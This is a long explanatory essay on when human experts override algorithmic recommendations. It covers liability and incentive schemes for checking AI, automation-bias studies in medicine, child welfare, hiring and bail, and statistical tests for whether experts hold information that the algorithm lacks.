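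They propose giving the intimidating recommendation less often and having the algorithm give no recommendation when it is unsure. Withholding a recommendation loses some information, but it frees experts to use what they know without fear of contradicting official advice.

This is theory, and field data rarely separate the two effects. A judge who jails more defendants after seeing "high risk" may have learned something about them or may fear blame for releasing them. McLaughlin and Spiess cite later work by Albright that isolates the effect of bail recommendations themselves and finds that they change how judges weigh risks. A lenient recommendation should also give a judge some protection from blame for releasing a defendant. If so, judges in Kentucky made less use of that protection for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

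People can also be blamed for following an algorithm. The most experienced IT workers in Allen and Choudhury's experiment expected to be held responsible for any damage, which made rejecting the tool's suggestion the safe choice. So whether blame discourages or encourages overriding depends on which action people will blame the expert for.

### How jurors judge a radiologist who overrides

In medicine, how blame and liability affect overriding depends partly on juries. Michael Bernstein, who studies diagnostic imaging at Brown University's medical school, and his colleagues have asked mock jurors to judge radiologists accused of missing a diagnosis.

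*Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) summarises an earlier experiment in which participants considered the radiologist more liable for a miss if an AI system had found the abnormality. They were more lenient if they also received data on the AI's accuracy. According to AJMC (2026), a managed care news outlet, a radiologist who contradicts the AI and misses something also looks more liable than one who misses it without any AI. Bernstein suggests this is because people overestimate AI's accuracy, so contradicting it looks careless. Telling jurors how often AI errs would correct that impression.

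In the cost model, an alert from the software is a "reject" recommendation, and a radiologist who clears the scan anyway is approving against it. Blame from these jurors is the extra cost. Suppose a radiologist regards a missed cancer as 99 times as bad as a needless follow-up, and so clears a scan only when at least 99 per cent sure that it is healthy. If blame makes it twice as bad to miss a cancer that the software marked, the radiologist will need to be 99.5 per cent sure. This halves the risk the radiologist will accept, so more healthy patients will have to come back for tests.

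Bernstein and colleagues' next experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, tested whether the radiologist's way of working affects the verdict. An earlier version of the paper, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports that 282 participants read about a hypothetical malpractice case. When the radiologist disagreed with the AI after reading the scan once, nearly 75 per cent of participants found a breach of duty, meaning that the radiologist had not shown the care expected of a reasonably prudent colleague. The share fell to 53 per cent when the radiologist had read the scan twice.

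The gap of about 22 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. If each version went to half the participants, the margin of error would be about 11 points either way. One of the researchers is at Penn State, whose press release *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* presents legal risk as a possible barrier to using AI in medicine, which a different workflow might lower.

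It is less clear why the second reading helped. *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, suggests that jurors may reward a deliberate process, and that a radiologist who reads only once may seem to be passively deferring to the machine. The first suggestion is plausible, but the second is odd because this radiologist had rejected the machine's finding. Jurors may have thought that someone who looks once and dismisses a warning has not taken it seriously.

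A hospital can use a second reading to reduce the radiologist's legal risk from overriding the AI without making overriding harder. Bernstein and colleagues also expect it to reduce anchoring on the AI's output, which assumes that the radiologist does the first reading before seeing that output. However, reading twice may take longer, and even with a second reading, over half the participants found a breach of duty.

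The participants judged a written case, and the results may not predict what happens in a real court, according to AJMC. It is also unknown whether reading an image twice protects a radiologist when the AI has missed the abnormality too. In that case, the radiologist would have followed a wrong recommendation instead of overriding a right one.

Courts also see an unrepresentative sample of overrides. A radiologist will not be sued for correctly dismissing 50 false alarms, but one mistaken dismissal may lead to a trial. If radiologists respond by agreeing with the software more often, they will also accept more of its mistakes. Bernstein told AJMC that his team had found that wrong AI output caused radiologists to err in cases they would have got right without it.

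### Sharing the cost of errors

Jurors decide who is at fault after the harm has happened, but a hospital or online clinic can give its doctors a reason to check the AI's diagnosis by deciding in advance how much of the cost they will bear.

*Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* gives a numerical example of such an arrangement. In the example, a doctor can confirm an AI diagnosis in five minutes with 90 per cent accuracy or make an independent diagnosis in ten minutes with 95 per cent accuracy. An error causes a loss of 2,000, and the extra effort of an independent diagnosis is equivalent to a loss of 60 for the doctor.

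The independent diagnosis reduces the expected loss by 5 per cent of 2,000, or 100. A doctor who bears the whole loss will spend 60 on the effort to avoid losing 100, but one who bears 40 per cent of it would save only 40 and will confirm whatever the AI proposes. The doctor will make the effort only when bearing more than 60 per cent of the loss, or more than 30 per cent if an error costs 4,000.

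In this example, the platform's cheapest policy is to give doctors 40 per cent of the liability, and at that share they still confirm the AI's diagnoses instead of making their own. Independent diagnosis takes twice as long, so the platform would need more doctors or longer queues, and doctors resist taking on liability. The policy therefore shifts part of the platform's losses to the doctors without making them check the AI more.

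The numbers are assumptions, chosen so that both outcomes are possible. The result also depends on the doctor being more accurate than the AI. If the AI were more accurate, liability for errors would rightly give doctors another reason to confirm its diagnoses. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) address a related question and conclude that making people liable for false statements produced by the systems they operate can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the output.

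### Bonuses and unwelcome explanations

Money can also affect what people choose to find out. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had people act as loan officers for a private American lender, with real loans of $10,000 at stake. Chan recruited all the participants online, so most were presumably not professional loan officers. There were 2,512 of them, according to Recruiting News Network's *Employees aren't questioning AI advice enough*.

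*Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025) describes a preregistered experiment in which each participant considered two loan applicants and could approve both or only one. An AI system had predicted each applicant's risk of default. Following its recommendation meant approving one loan, and approving both counted as an override. Participants' pay depended on loan repayment for half of them but not for the rest.

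Chan also varied whether participants saw an explanation of the prediction. Some always saw one, some never did, and others could choose whether to see it. The explanation could be a vague description of how the system worked, a breakdown of the financial facts behind the riskier applicant's score, or a breakdown that also included race and gender.

When explanations showed that the AI had penalised non-white or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have maximised the lender's profit. These overrides were mistakes for a lender who cares only about repayment, but a participant who objected to the penalty had good reason to reject the advice, even if the prediction was accurate.

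Participants whose bonuses depended on repayment wanted to see the AI's predictions but avoided the explanations. Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance. Someone who avoids the explanations can follow the profitable advice without learning that the AI penalises women, and so doesn't have to choose between a bonus and a clear conscience.

Two versions of the study support Chan's interpretation. In one, Chan replaced the applicants' race and gender with whether their telephone numbers were odd or even. In the other, Chan presented the explanation as purely financial. The avoidance faded in both. If people with money at stake had avoided explanations because they thought them no help in predicting repayment, they should have avoided these too.

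A lender that pays its staff according to whether loans are repaid may therefore see fewer overrides because staff follow the AI without asking how it reached its predictions, which the lender would not want. The fall in overrides would look the same in the lender's records if staff had read every explanation and agreed with it.

A second experiment showed a problem besides avoidance. Participants had to guess whether a past borrower had repaid, and they undervalued explanations even when these added to their private information and made their decisions more accurate. Chan attributes this to participants not thinking through what they would do after each possible explanation. Suppose a loan officer knows that an applicant has just lost a job. If the explanation shows that the AI's score already reflects the job loss, the officer should leave the score alone, but if it doesn't, the officer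 may have grounds to override. The explanation is valuable because the right decision depends on what it shows, but people have to imagine both possibilities to see that.

### Paying people to check a reliable algorithm

Checking an AI's answer takes effort, and it can be rational to skip it. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes a worker who can accept an AI's answer or solve the problem alone. The worker solves it alone only if they are more likely than the AI to be right, by a margin greater than the cost of the effort divided by the amount at stake. If the effort costs $2 and $20 depends on the answer, that margin is 10 percentage points, so a worker who would be right 88 per cent of the time will accept the answer of an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time.

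Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that this problem gets worse as AI gets better. According to Wharton, their "human-AI contracting paradox" is that the less often an AI system fails, the more a firm has to pay people to check it properly.

Suppose checking an answer costs a worker $1 of effort and always reveals any error, and the firm pays a bonus for each correct answer. If the AI is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, checking raises the worker's chance of a bonus by 10 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $10 to be worth the effort. The minimum rises to $100 at an error rate of 1 per cent and $1,000 at 0.1 per cent. The firm also has to pay the bonus in almost every case, because nearly all the answers are correct even without checking.

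A firm may therefore give up checks that would save more than they cost. If each uncaught error costs the firm $1,000 and the AI is wrong 1 per cent of the time, a check saves $10 on average and takes $1 of effort. But the firm would have to pay about $100 per case to get staff to do it. Bastani and Cachon conclude that a rational firm may delay adopting the better AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps its staff alert.

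Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version of the argument and treat Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case. Their proof makes the assumptions clear:

- The firm cannot observe effort and pays only according to the accuracy of the answers.
- Workers care about pay and effort, and know how often the AI is wrong.
- Payments can't be negative, so the firm cannot fine a worker for an error.

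Under a fixed payment for each correct answer, average pay must rise at least in proportion to 1/*e*, where *e* is the AI's error rate. Yin and colleagues also show that pay must rise as errors become rarer under any scheme based on accuracy, although the minimum they prove for such schemes rises much more slowly. For a worker who is indifferent to risk, it rises with the logarithm of 1/*e*. When errors fall from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, 1/*e* grows a hundredfold but its logarithm only triples. A well-designed scheme might therefore cost far less than the fixed payment, though the minimum doesn't guarantee that such a scheme exists.

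Without the ban on fines, a fine of $100 for each uncaught error would also make checking worthwhile in the example with a 1 per cent error rate, and a worker who checked everything would never pay it. But the fine has to grow as errors become rarer, and at some point few employees could pay it. Malpractice liability works somewhat like such a fine, but jurors may also punish a careful doctor who overrode the AI and was unlucky, so liability deters some good overrides along with the careless ones.

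Professional pride is also missing from the argument. A doctor who checks a scan because a patient's life may depend on it does not need a bonus for each correct answer. According to Wharton's summary, professional norms cannot sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but a model of self-interested workers can't establish that claim about behaviour.

Yin and colleagues propose paying workers to catch planted errors. The firm makes the AI give a wrong answer in a small, random share of cases where the firm already knows the right one, and pays a bonus for each planted error the worker corrects. If 5 per cent of cases contain a planted error, a $20 bonus makes it worthwhile for the worker to do a check that costs them $1. The firm pays only about $1 per case on average, however rarely the AI errs on its own.

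Planting errors in the AI's output works because workers can't tell which errors are planted, so they have to check every case. It requires a supply of cases with known answers and control over what the AI displays. A hospital would also have to make sure no planted error affected a patient's treatment.

Bastani and Cachon advise using AI whose weaknesses are predictable, because people can then check only the cases where it is likely to fail. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon describes knowing when to step in as a separate skill from reviewing or correcting the AI's work. A radiologist who knows which conditions the software reads badly can concentrate on those. In the bonus example, the system is wrong 1 per cent of the time. If all its errors fell within a recognisable tenth of cases, the error rate in those cases would be 10 per cent and a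 $10 bonus would be enough.

The argument also assumes that workers know the AI's true error rate. A $100 bonus will not persuade a worker to check if they think the rate is 0.1 per cent when it is really 1 per cent. In a separate model, from *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026), people who overestimate an AI system reduce their effort too much, and over some range a more capable system then leads to worse joint results. When people underestimate the system, improvements still help, but more slowly.

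Some evidence suggests that people make less effort when they see a confident AI prediction. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found this in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, and Dell'Acqua tested the same idea on 181 professional recruiters in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. But Agarwal and colleagues also found that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. Paying such people more to check the AI would not correct their overconfidence, and they might use the extra effort to find reasons to override the AI when it was right.

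## Do experts notice when the algorithm is wrong?

Paying experts to check an algorithm achieves little if they can't recognise its mistakes. Automation bias can lead people to make two kinds of mistake. In an *error of commission*, a person acts on a false prompt, as when a radiologist orders a biopsy because software has marked harmless tissue. In an *error of omission*, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a visible tumour on an unmarked scan.

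A high rate of agreement doesn't show whether experts notice an algorithm's errors. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that people who use RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, agree with it 96.8 per cent of the time. Only 18 per cent of the prisoners it flags reoffend. Staff see the system's assessment first and only have to confirm or modify it, which probably encourages agreement, but they might have reached many of the same assessments alone. To detect automation bias, researchers need to know which recommendations were wrong and what evidence the expert had against them.

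### A fault in the child-welfare score

Until December 2017, a software fault caused Allegheny County's screening tool to display wrong scores, which made it possible to test whether experts notice when the algorithm is wrong. Some of the tool's queries to the county's databases wrongly returned zero, so it scored families as if part of their history didn't exist.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores from the correct records and compared them with the scores workers had seen. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

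Suppose the screen shows a score of 13 for two families, but the second should have scored 19 because the tool missed its earlier contact with the county. Workers who rely only on the displayed score will investigate both kinds of family equally often. If they investigate the second kind more often, they must be using other information.

After removing cases in which workers had no choice, De-Arteaga and colleagues had 27,575 entries, each for one child in one report.

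| What the screen showed | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Score of 11–15, too low | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15, correct or too high | About 30% |
| Mandatory investigation, all cases | 66% |
| Mandatory investigation, shown by mistake | 57% |

Workers were good at avoiding errors of omission. When the correct score made an investigation mandatory, they investigated about the same share of children regardless of the score displayed, even when the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low. The visits that followed suggest they were right. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county offered services to more than half of those whose displayed score was too low and to 15 per cent of the rest.

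The evidence on errors of commission is weaker. Workers overrode 43 per cent of the mandatory flags that appeared by mistake, compared with 34 per cent of all mandatory flags. (The 21 per cent given earlier comes from a different count.) Below the highest scores, workers treated families whose scores were mistakenly high much like other families with the same displayed score.

Workers who never looked at the score would pass this test too. De-Arteaga and colleagues reply that decisions changed when the tool was introduced. Among children whose correct score was in the mandatory range, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent, while the overall rate stayed at about 45 per cent. This doesn't fully settle whether workers used the score. If the displayed score caused the rise, children with a wrongly low score should have been investigated less often than the others, but workers investigated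 them just as often. Badly wrong scores were uncommon, so the similar rates may be due to chance.

In this study, a "wrong" score is one that the tool miscalculated because of a fault. A worker who corrected for the fault made the decision that the tool would have recommended if it had worked properly. The study therefore can't show whether workers also recognise families for whom a properly calculated score is misleading, which is a harder task.

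The workers also do not seem to have noticed the fault itself, although they made up for it in individual cases for more than a year. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers might have discovered it if the tool had displayed the inputs behind each score, but might equally have trusted those inputs and stopped opening the original records.

In a later paper with almost the same title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova call these decisions corrective overrides and reach the same main conclusion. They find smaller racial and socioeconomic gaps in the workers' decisions than in the algorithm's recommendations alone. Cheng and colleagues, who studied the same county in overlapping years, also found smaller racial gaps.

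De-Arteaga and colleagues also describe a study of judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations that contained human errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but were more likely to go along with mistakenly low ones for violent offences. They may have noticed only the errors that made recommendations too high, or they may have noticed none, since judges who generally prefer shorter sentences would produce the same pattern.

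### The largest errors got the least correction

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports nearly the opposite result from an experiment in Zurich. In autumn 2021, 184 people, mostly students, predicted how American teenagers had ranked in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each teenager, such as favourite subject and family background, and a recommended answer from either a statistical model or another person. They could submit the recommendation or change it. Accurate answers earned more money, but nobody learned during the experiment how well they were doing.

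Participants changed 63 per cent of the algorithm's recommendations. They changed 60 per cent of the least accurate quarter, which were off by at least 26 percentiles, and 64 per cent of the rest. When they changed a recommendation, they moved it by an average of 9.6 percentiles if it was in the least accurate quarter and 11.3 if it was not. Their final answers were off by an average of 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 for a second group of 108 people who had to submit the recommendations unchanged.

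There was no reason to expect the participants to find the model's worst errors, because they had only the same nine facts as the model. It made a large error when a teenager did much better or worse than others with a similar profile, and the participants could not have predicted that from the information on the screen.

Participants still did slightly worse than chance, which is odd. Everyone judged the same 20 teenagers, and only about five recommendations counted as large errors, so an unusual feature of one or two profiles could explain the gap of four percentage points. Participants also tended to leave very high and very low recommendations alone, which would produce such a gap if the large errors were among them.

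Most of this doesn't count as automation bias, since participants had no evidence against the recommendations they accepted. Sele and Chugunova do find a small bias towards the algorithm. The model and the human advisers gave almost identical numbers, but when participants changed a recommendation, they moved it about 0.9 percentiles less if it came from the model.

### Physicians who saw the outcomes

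If the Zurich participants failed partly because they got no feedback, people who see the result of each decision should do better. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* on 223 physicians recruited through an online survey platform.

The physicians imagined treating a rare disease with a drug still under development, both invented by the researchers. Each physician saw 60 patients one at a time, half of whom an AI system had supposedly classified as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The classification was meaningless, because the drug had the same effect on both groups. The drug worked moderately well in the first experiment, with 105 physicians, and had no effect in the second, with 118.

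| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with and without the drug | 70% and 20% | 70% and 70% |
| Given the drug: "high" and "low" sensitivity | 89% and 56% | 78% and 37% |
| Physicians' rating of the drug's effect (0–100): "high" and "low" | 69.5 and 51.0 | 67.6 and 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the false label would have harmed real patients. The average physician withheld the drug from 13 of the 30 "low" patients. Since the drug raised the recovery rate by 50 percentage points, this would have meant between six and seven fewer recoveries. Among the "high" patients, there would have been one or two fewer.

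The second experiment is more worrying because the physicians had better evidence. On average, they gave the drug to 11 of the "low" patients and withheld it from 19, and about 70 per cent of each group recovered. That should have made them doubt that the drug worked, but they rated its effect at 47.

Part of this mistake has little to do with AI. The ratings for "high" patients, 69.5 and 67.6, are close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Physicians may have reported how often treated patients got better without subtracting how often untreated patients did. The AI's label seems to explain the gap of roughly 20 points between the two groups of patients.

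In the first experiment, the only one in which Vinas and colleagues measured attitudes to AI, physicians who thought the AI reliable or liked AI in general did not follow its label noticeably more than others. The researchers did not tell physicians whether the AI had been validated, and because the disease was invented, physicians had no medical knowledge to weigh against the label. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the AI may have been sensible in those circumstances. This justification is reasonable for the first few patients but weakens with each recovery the physician sees.

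### Tumour cells and heart sounds

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of cells that were tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with predictions from a neural network that detects and counts cells. The network was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, partly because it had been trained on only one of the three collections the images came from.

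The experts estimated the share of tumour cells more accurately overall with the AI. But in 7 per cent of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong estimate after seeing a wrong prediction. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, the minimum share of tumour cells for a type of DNA test.

The 7 per cent is a share of all assisted estimates, not just those in which the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong. If only 20 of every 100 estimates were of that kind, seven reversals would mean that experts gave way in 35 per cent of them. But some experts would have changed their answers after two weeks without any AI, and the experiment had no group that made both estimates unaided.

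Rosbach and colleagues set a time limit for half of the images. Under time pressure, experts relied more on the AI, and the wrong answers they adopted were further from the truth, but they did not reverse correct answers more often. Experts with more experience, or more confidence in their unaided estimates, relied on the AI less. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) had already reported the 7 per cent figure, so the main results date from before 2026.

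Scepticism about AI may not help experts find its errors. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate. Human experts had written all the advice, but radiologists rated it lower when it was labelled as coming from AI. Such a label doesn't show which advice is wrong, and *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* concludes that physicians could not effectively filter out inaccurate advice.

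*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026) tested whether physicians notice when an AI system deteriorates. According to Neely's commentary *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026), 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of a system whose accuracy fell from 90 per cent to 60, then 50, and finally zero. The physicians' own accuracy fell from about 81 per cent to about 58. Only 6 of the 48 remarked without prompting that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly.

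Neely takes this as a failure of oversight, which it partly was. But every AI answer in the last stage was wrong, so physicians who were right 58 per cent of the time must have overridden the AI in most cases, though still not often enough. At the start they overrode it too often, scoring 81 per cent when they would have scored 90 by accepting every answer. Neely's summary doesn't give how well they would have classified the same sounds alone, so we can't tell how much harm the AI did in the last stage.

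One group of physicians had to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer. This did not improve performance, and in the last stage they were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. With so few participants, the gap could be due to chance, but it gives no support to the idea that judging first protects people from a failing system. (A later section compares this with other remedies.)

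The test also simulated a more severe failure than most real ones. In the last stage, the researchers deliberately mismatched what the physicians heard and saw. Few medical systems go from half right to always wrong. More than a third of the participants were still in training.

### Can a better algorithm make people less careful?

The physicians who judged heart sounds had to work out for themselves how reliable the AI was. Dell'Acqua told recruiters how accurate their algorithm was, to see whether those with a better one would put in less effort.

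The theory behind the experiment resembles the earlier argument about paying people to check. In a simplified version, a recruiter can accept the AI's answer or do a thorough check that always finds the right one. Suppose the recruiter dislikes the effort of checking as much as losing 20 percentage points of accuracy, so that checking is worth 100 − 20 = 80. If the AI is right 75 per cent of the time, the recruiter will check and always be right. If it is right 85 per cent of the time, the recruiter will accept its answers, and the recruiter's accuracy will fall to 85 per cent. The better AI leaves the recruiter better off but the employer worse off. Real checks are fallible, so the actual effect should be smaller.

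In the experiment, 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 applications for a software job. They judged only whether the applicant's mathematical ability was good enough for an interview. Dell'Acqua had built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a maths test, so the right answers were known. He randomly assigned recruiters to work with no AI or with an algorithm that was right about 75, about 85 or 100 per cent of the time. Software engineers had built the two imperfect algorithms for an earlier study.

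Recruiters practised on 12 applications, with feedback after each, and then assessed 32 without feedback. Each recruiter could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

On average, recruiters with AI did better than those without it. But those with the 85 per cent algorithm followed it more often, spent less time on each application and made less accurate assessments than those with the 75 per cent one. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, not for the decision to interview or reject alone. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a worse algorithm leads to better hiring decisions, but better evidence that people look less carefully when they expect the algorithm to be right.

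The more experienced recruiters produced most of the effect. They did better than their less experienced colleagues with the 75 per cent algorithm and worse with the other two, because they departed from the advice more often. Some recruiters overrode even the perfect algorithm, though the instructions stated its accuracy. An attentive recruiter with a poor algorithm could still do worse than a better algorithm working alone, so an employer choosing between algorithms should also compare the recruiters' results with those of the better algorithm on its own.

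### Why the child-welfare workers did better

None of these studies varied the circumstances one at a time, so any explanation of why the Allegheny workers did better is partly a guess. The most likely one is that they had other sources of information. They had spoken to the caller, and they could open the county's records, which still contained the history the tool had read as zero. They had also learned the job before the tool existed and knew how to interpret those records. De-Arteaga and colleagues give both reasons and ask whether workers who have always had a score would do as well.

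The Zurich participants could consult only the model's own inputs. The pathologists could examine the image, but judging the proportion of tumour cells by eye is so difficult that experts often disagree. Having the raw evidence helps only if the expert can, in at least some cases, read it more reliably than the algorithm.

Whether experts notice an error also depends more on how implausible it looks than on its size. A low score for a family with a long record of serious reports will look wrong to anyone who opens the file, but a prediction that is off by 30 percentiles may look reasonable beside the profile it came from. In the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, physicians could not detect the false label from any single patient, because a "high" patient who stayed ill or a "low" one who recovered was only mildly surprising. They had to compare recovery rates across dozens of patients,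 which few people do in their heads.

That may be why feedback helped them so little. They learned only whether each patient had recovered, and had to infer from that whether the label was right. The child-welfare workers got no immediate feedback on their decisions. Feedback is probably more useful when it shows directly that a recommendation was wrong, as in the recruiters' practice rounds, where they could compare the AI's advice with the correct answer.

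The role of time is less clear. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that workers had time to inspect the records. The pathologists made larger mistakes under time pressure, but not more of them, and they reversed some correct answers even with no time limit.

A 2026 commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, which Duke Health's *Comment* summarises, lists four conditions for effective oversight of medical AI: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. The Allegheny workers did not fully meet these conditions, since they knew little about how the tool worked and needed a supervisor's approval to override its strongest recommendations. The physicians treating the invented disease could overrule the AI with a click, but knew nothing about their patients except the label the AI had given them. Knowing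 the details of a case seems to matter more for catching errors in it than knowing how the system works.

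## What can an expert know that the algorithm does not?

Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book compared clinicians with formulas, gave the standard example of when to ignore a formula. Suppose an equation based on a man's habits gives a 90 per cent chance that he will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that the man has just broken his leg. The observer should predict that the man will stay at home, however good the equation's record is.

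Meehl thought a broken leg justified overriding an equation's prediction that someone would go to the cinema, because the injury is an objective fact, almost rules out the trip, and is too rare for the equation to have allowed for it. But he warned that people who are free to make exceptions make too many. They treat ordinary impressions as if they were broken legs, and overturn more correct predictions than wrong ones.

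If the equation gives a 90 per cent chance that the man will go out, a new fact justifies overriding it only if that fact is more than nine times as common on nights when he stays in as on nights when he goes out, because 90 per cent means odds of 9 to 1. A broken leg easily meets this test. But if he looks tired, and this is twice as common on nights when he stays in, the odds of his going out fall only to 4.5 to 1, or 82 per cent. Tiredness is relevant, but not enough to justify overriding the equation.

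The Allegheny screener who knew that the father behind a high score was in jail had a fact close to the broken leg. A defendant's manner in court is probably more like the tired look (the next section covers whether some judges use such facts well). An expert's confidence doesn't show which kind of fact they have, so researchers have looked for a test based on records of decisions and outcomes.

### A test for private information

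An expert can know something useful that the algorithm does not and still predict less accurately, so comparing their accuracy is not enough to detect that knowledge. For example, a doctor may know which patients take blood thinners, information a formula lacks, but weigh blood tests so badly that the formula still predicts better. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) therefore tests whether the expert's judgment still predicts the outcome among cases where the algorithm has identical data.

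The test has four steps:

1. Pair up cases that have the same values, or nearly the same, on every fact the algorithm uses.
2. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the expert's two decisions and leave the outcomes where they are.
3. Count the errors in this shuffled record, and repeat the shuffling many times.
4. See how often a shuffled record has as few errors as the real one.

If the expert used only the algorithm's inputs, the two decisions in a pair are interchangeable, so the real record should look like the shuffled ones. If hardly any shuffled record does as well as the real one, the expert must have used something else that predicts the outcome.

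Experts pass the test only if the outside information that influences them helps predict the outcome. Alur and colleagues cite a study in which judges gave longer juvenile sentences after Louisiana State University's football team lost unexpectedly. No risk score includes football results, but the judges gained no useful information from them because they don't predict reoffending.

The researchers applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with bleeding in the stomach or bowel between 2014 and 2018. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which assigns points based on nine facts such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. An emergency doctor decided whether to admit each patient. Patients had a bad outcome if they needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return to hospital within 30 days.

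| Rule for admission | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with a bad outcome who were admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's judgment | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Guidelines allow patients with a score of 0 or 1 to go home, so the second row shows the official rule. It produced more correct decisions than the doctors and missed only slightly more of the patients who needed care.

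Yet the doctors passed the test. In 44 of 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, the doctors had admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. Swapping the decisions would have changed the number of errors only in these pairs. The doctors had admitted the right patient in 42 of them, compared with about 22 expected from guessing. None of the 1,000 shuffled records did as well. No algorithm limited to these nine facts could have captured everything the doctors used.

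The result doesn't show how much the doctors knew. The other 956 pairs provide no evidence, because in each, both patients received the same decision or had the same outcome. The score also sorts blood measurements into a few bands, so two "identical" patients may have had different readings, which another algorithm could easily use. Alur and colleagues report similar results when they defined the inputs in other ways.

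Another problem is that an admitted patient can have an urgent procedure they would have missed if discharged, and the procedure then makes the admission look right. The researchers point out that a different specialist usually decided on the procedure, and that their data showed which discharged patients came back. Both facts reduce the problem but probably don't remove it.

### Experts who see the same image

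Identical pairs are almost impossible to find when the input is an X-ray. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, instead group cases that a set of algorithms can't tell apart. Using 500 chest X-rays and eight programs from the leaderboard of a public competition, they studied diagnoses of atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. All eight programs reported the condition in the same 148 patients, nearly 30 per cent of the sample.

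Three radiologists who saw only the X-rays could still separate some of the healthy patients in this group from the sick ones. Their reported success rates imply that 106 of the 148 had the condition and 42 did not. From those totals we can work out what would have happened if each radiologist had overridden the programs whenever they disagreed:

| | Overrides | Corrective overrides | Change in correct diagnoses |
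|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 35 | 18 | +1 |
| Radiologist 2 | 49 | 20 | −9 |
| Radiologist 3 | 15 | 8 | +1 |

Two of the three radiologists barely cleared the threshold of one half described in the first section, and the third fell short. Their readings were still informative. When the first radiologist saw no collapse, the chance that the patient had the condition was 49 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the whole group. That difference could help a doctor decide whom to examine further, but it is a weak reason to override a prediction.

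A diagnosis counted as correct if most of a group of five other radiologists made it, which may favour human readers who share their habits. The agreement among the eight programs is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all learned from the same collection of X-rays. Results were similar for two other chest conditions, but the sample was too small to draw conclusions about the remaining two.

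### Advisers who talk to students

Students tell college advisers things that no university database contains. One student told an adviser at Georgia State University that a medical condition ruled out walking long distances. The adviser made a timetable with classrooms close together, and the student earned high grades that term.

Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, looked for the effects of such knowledge in a randomised trial of students who entered the university in 2016. Five specially trained advisers, using software that flagged academic risk, worked with one group of students, while the other group had ordinary advisers. The first group's grade average was 0.16 points higher after four years, and its graduation rate was 7 per cent higher after six. None of the other ten institutions in the trial found a significant benefit.

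The trial shows that the whole programme worked at Georgia State, but not whether the advisers' private information contributed. Schechtman and colleagues call an intervention "expertly targeted" if it helps the student, the adviser chose it because of a fact the algorithm lacked, and it helps more because of that fact. They prove that records of decisions and outcomes alone cannot establish all three conditions.

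They therefore used a version of Alur's test as a first screen. Advisers had logged 20 kinds of intervention, such as recommending a timetable or sending a student to career counselling. For each kind, the researchers checked whether receiving it predicted a student's grades or return the next term, among students with similar recorded backgrounds. The five kinds that passed made up 5,615 of the 8,385 interventions. The researchers therefore estimated that advisers plausibly targeted two-thirds of their interventions using information outside the algorithm.

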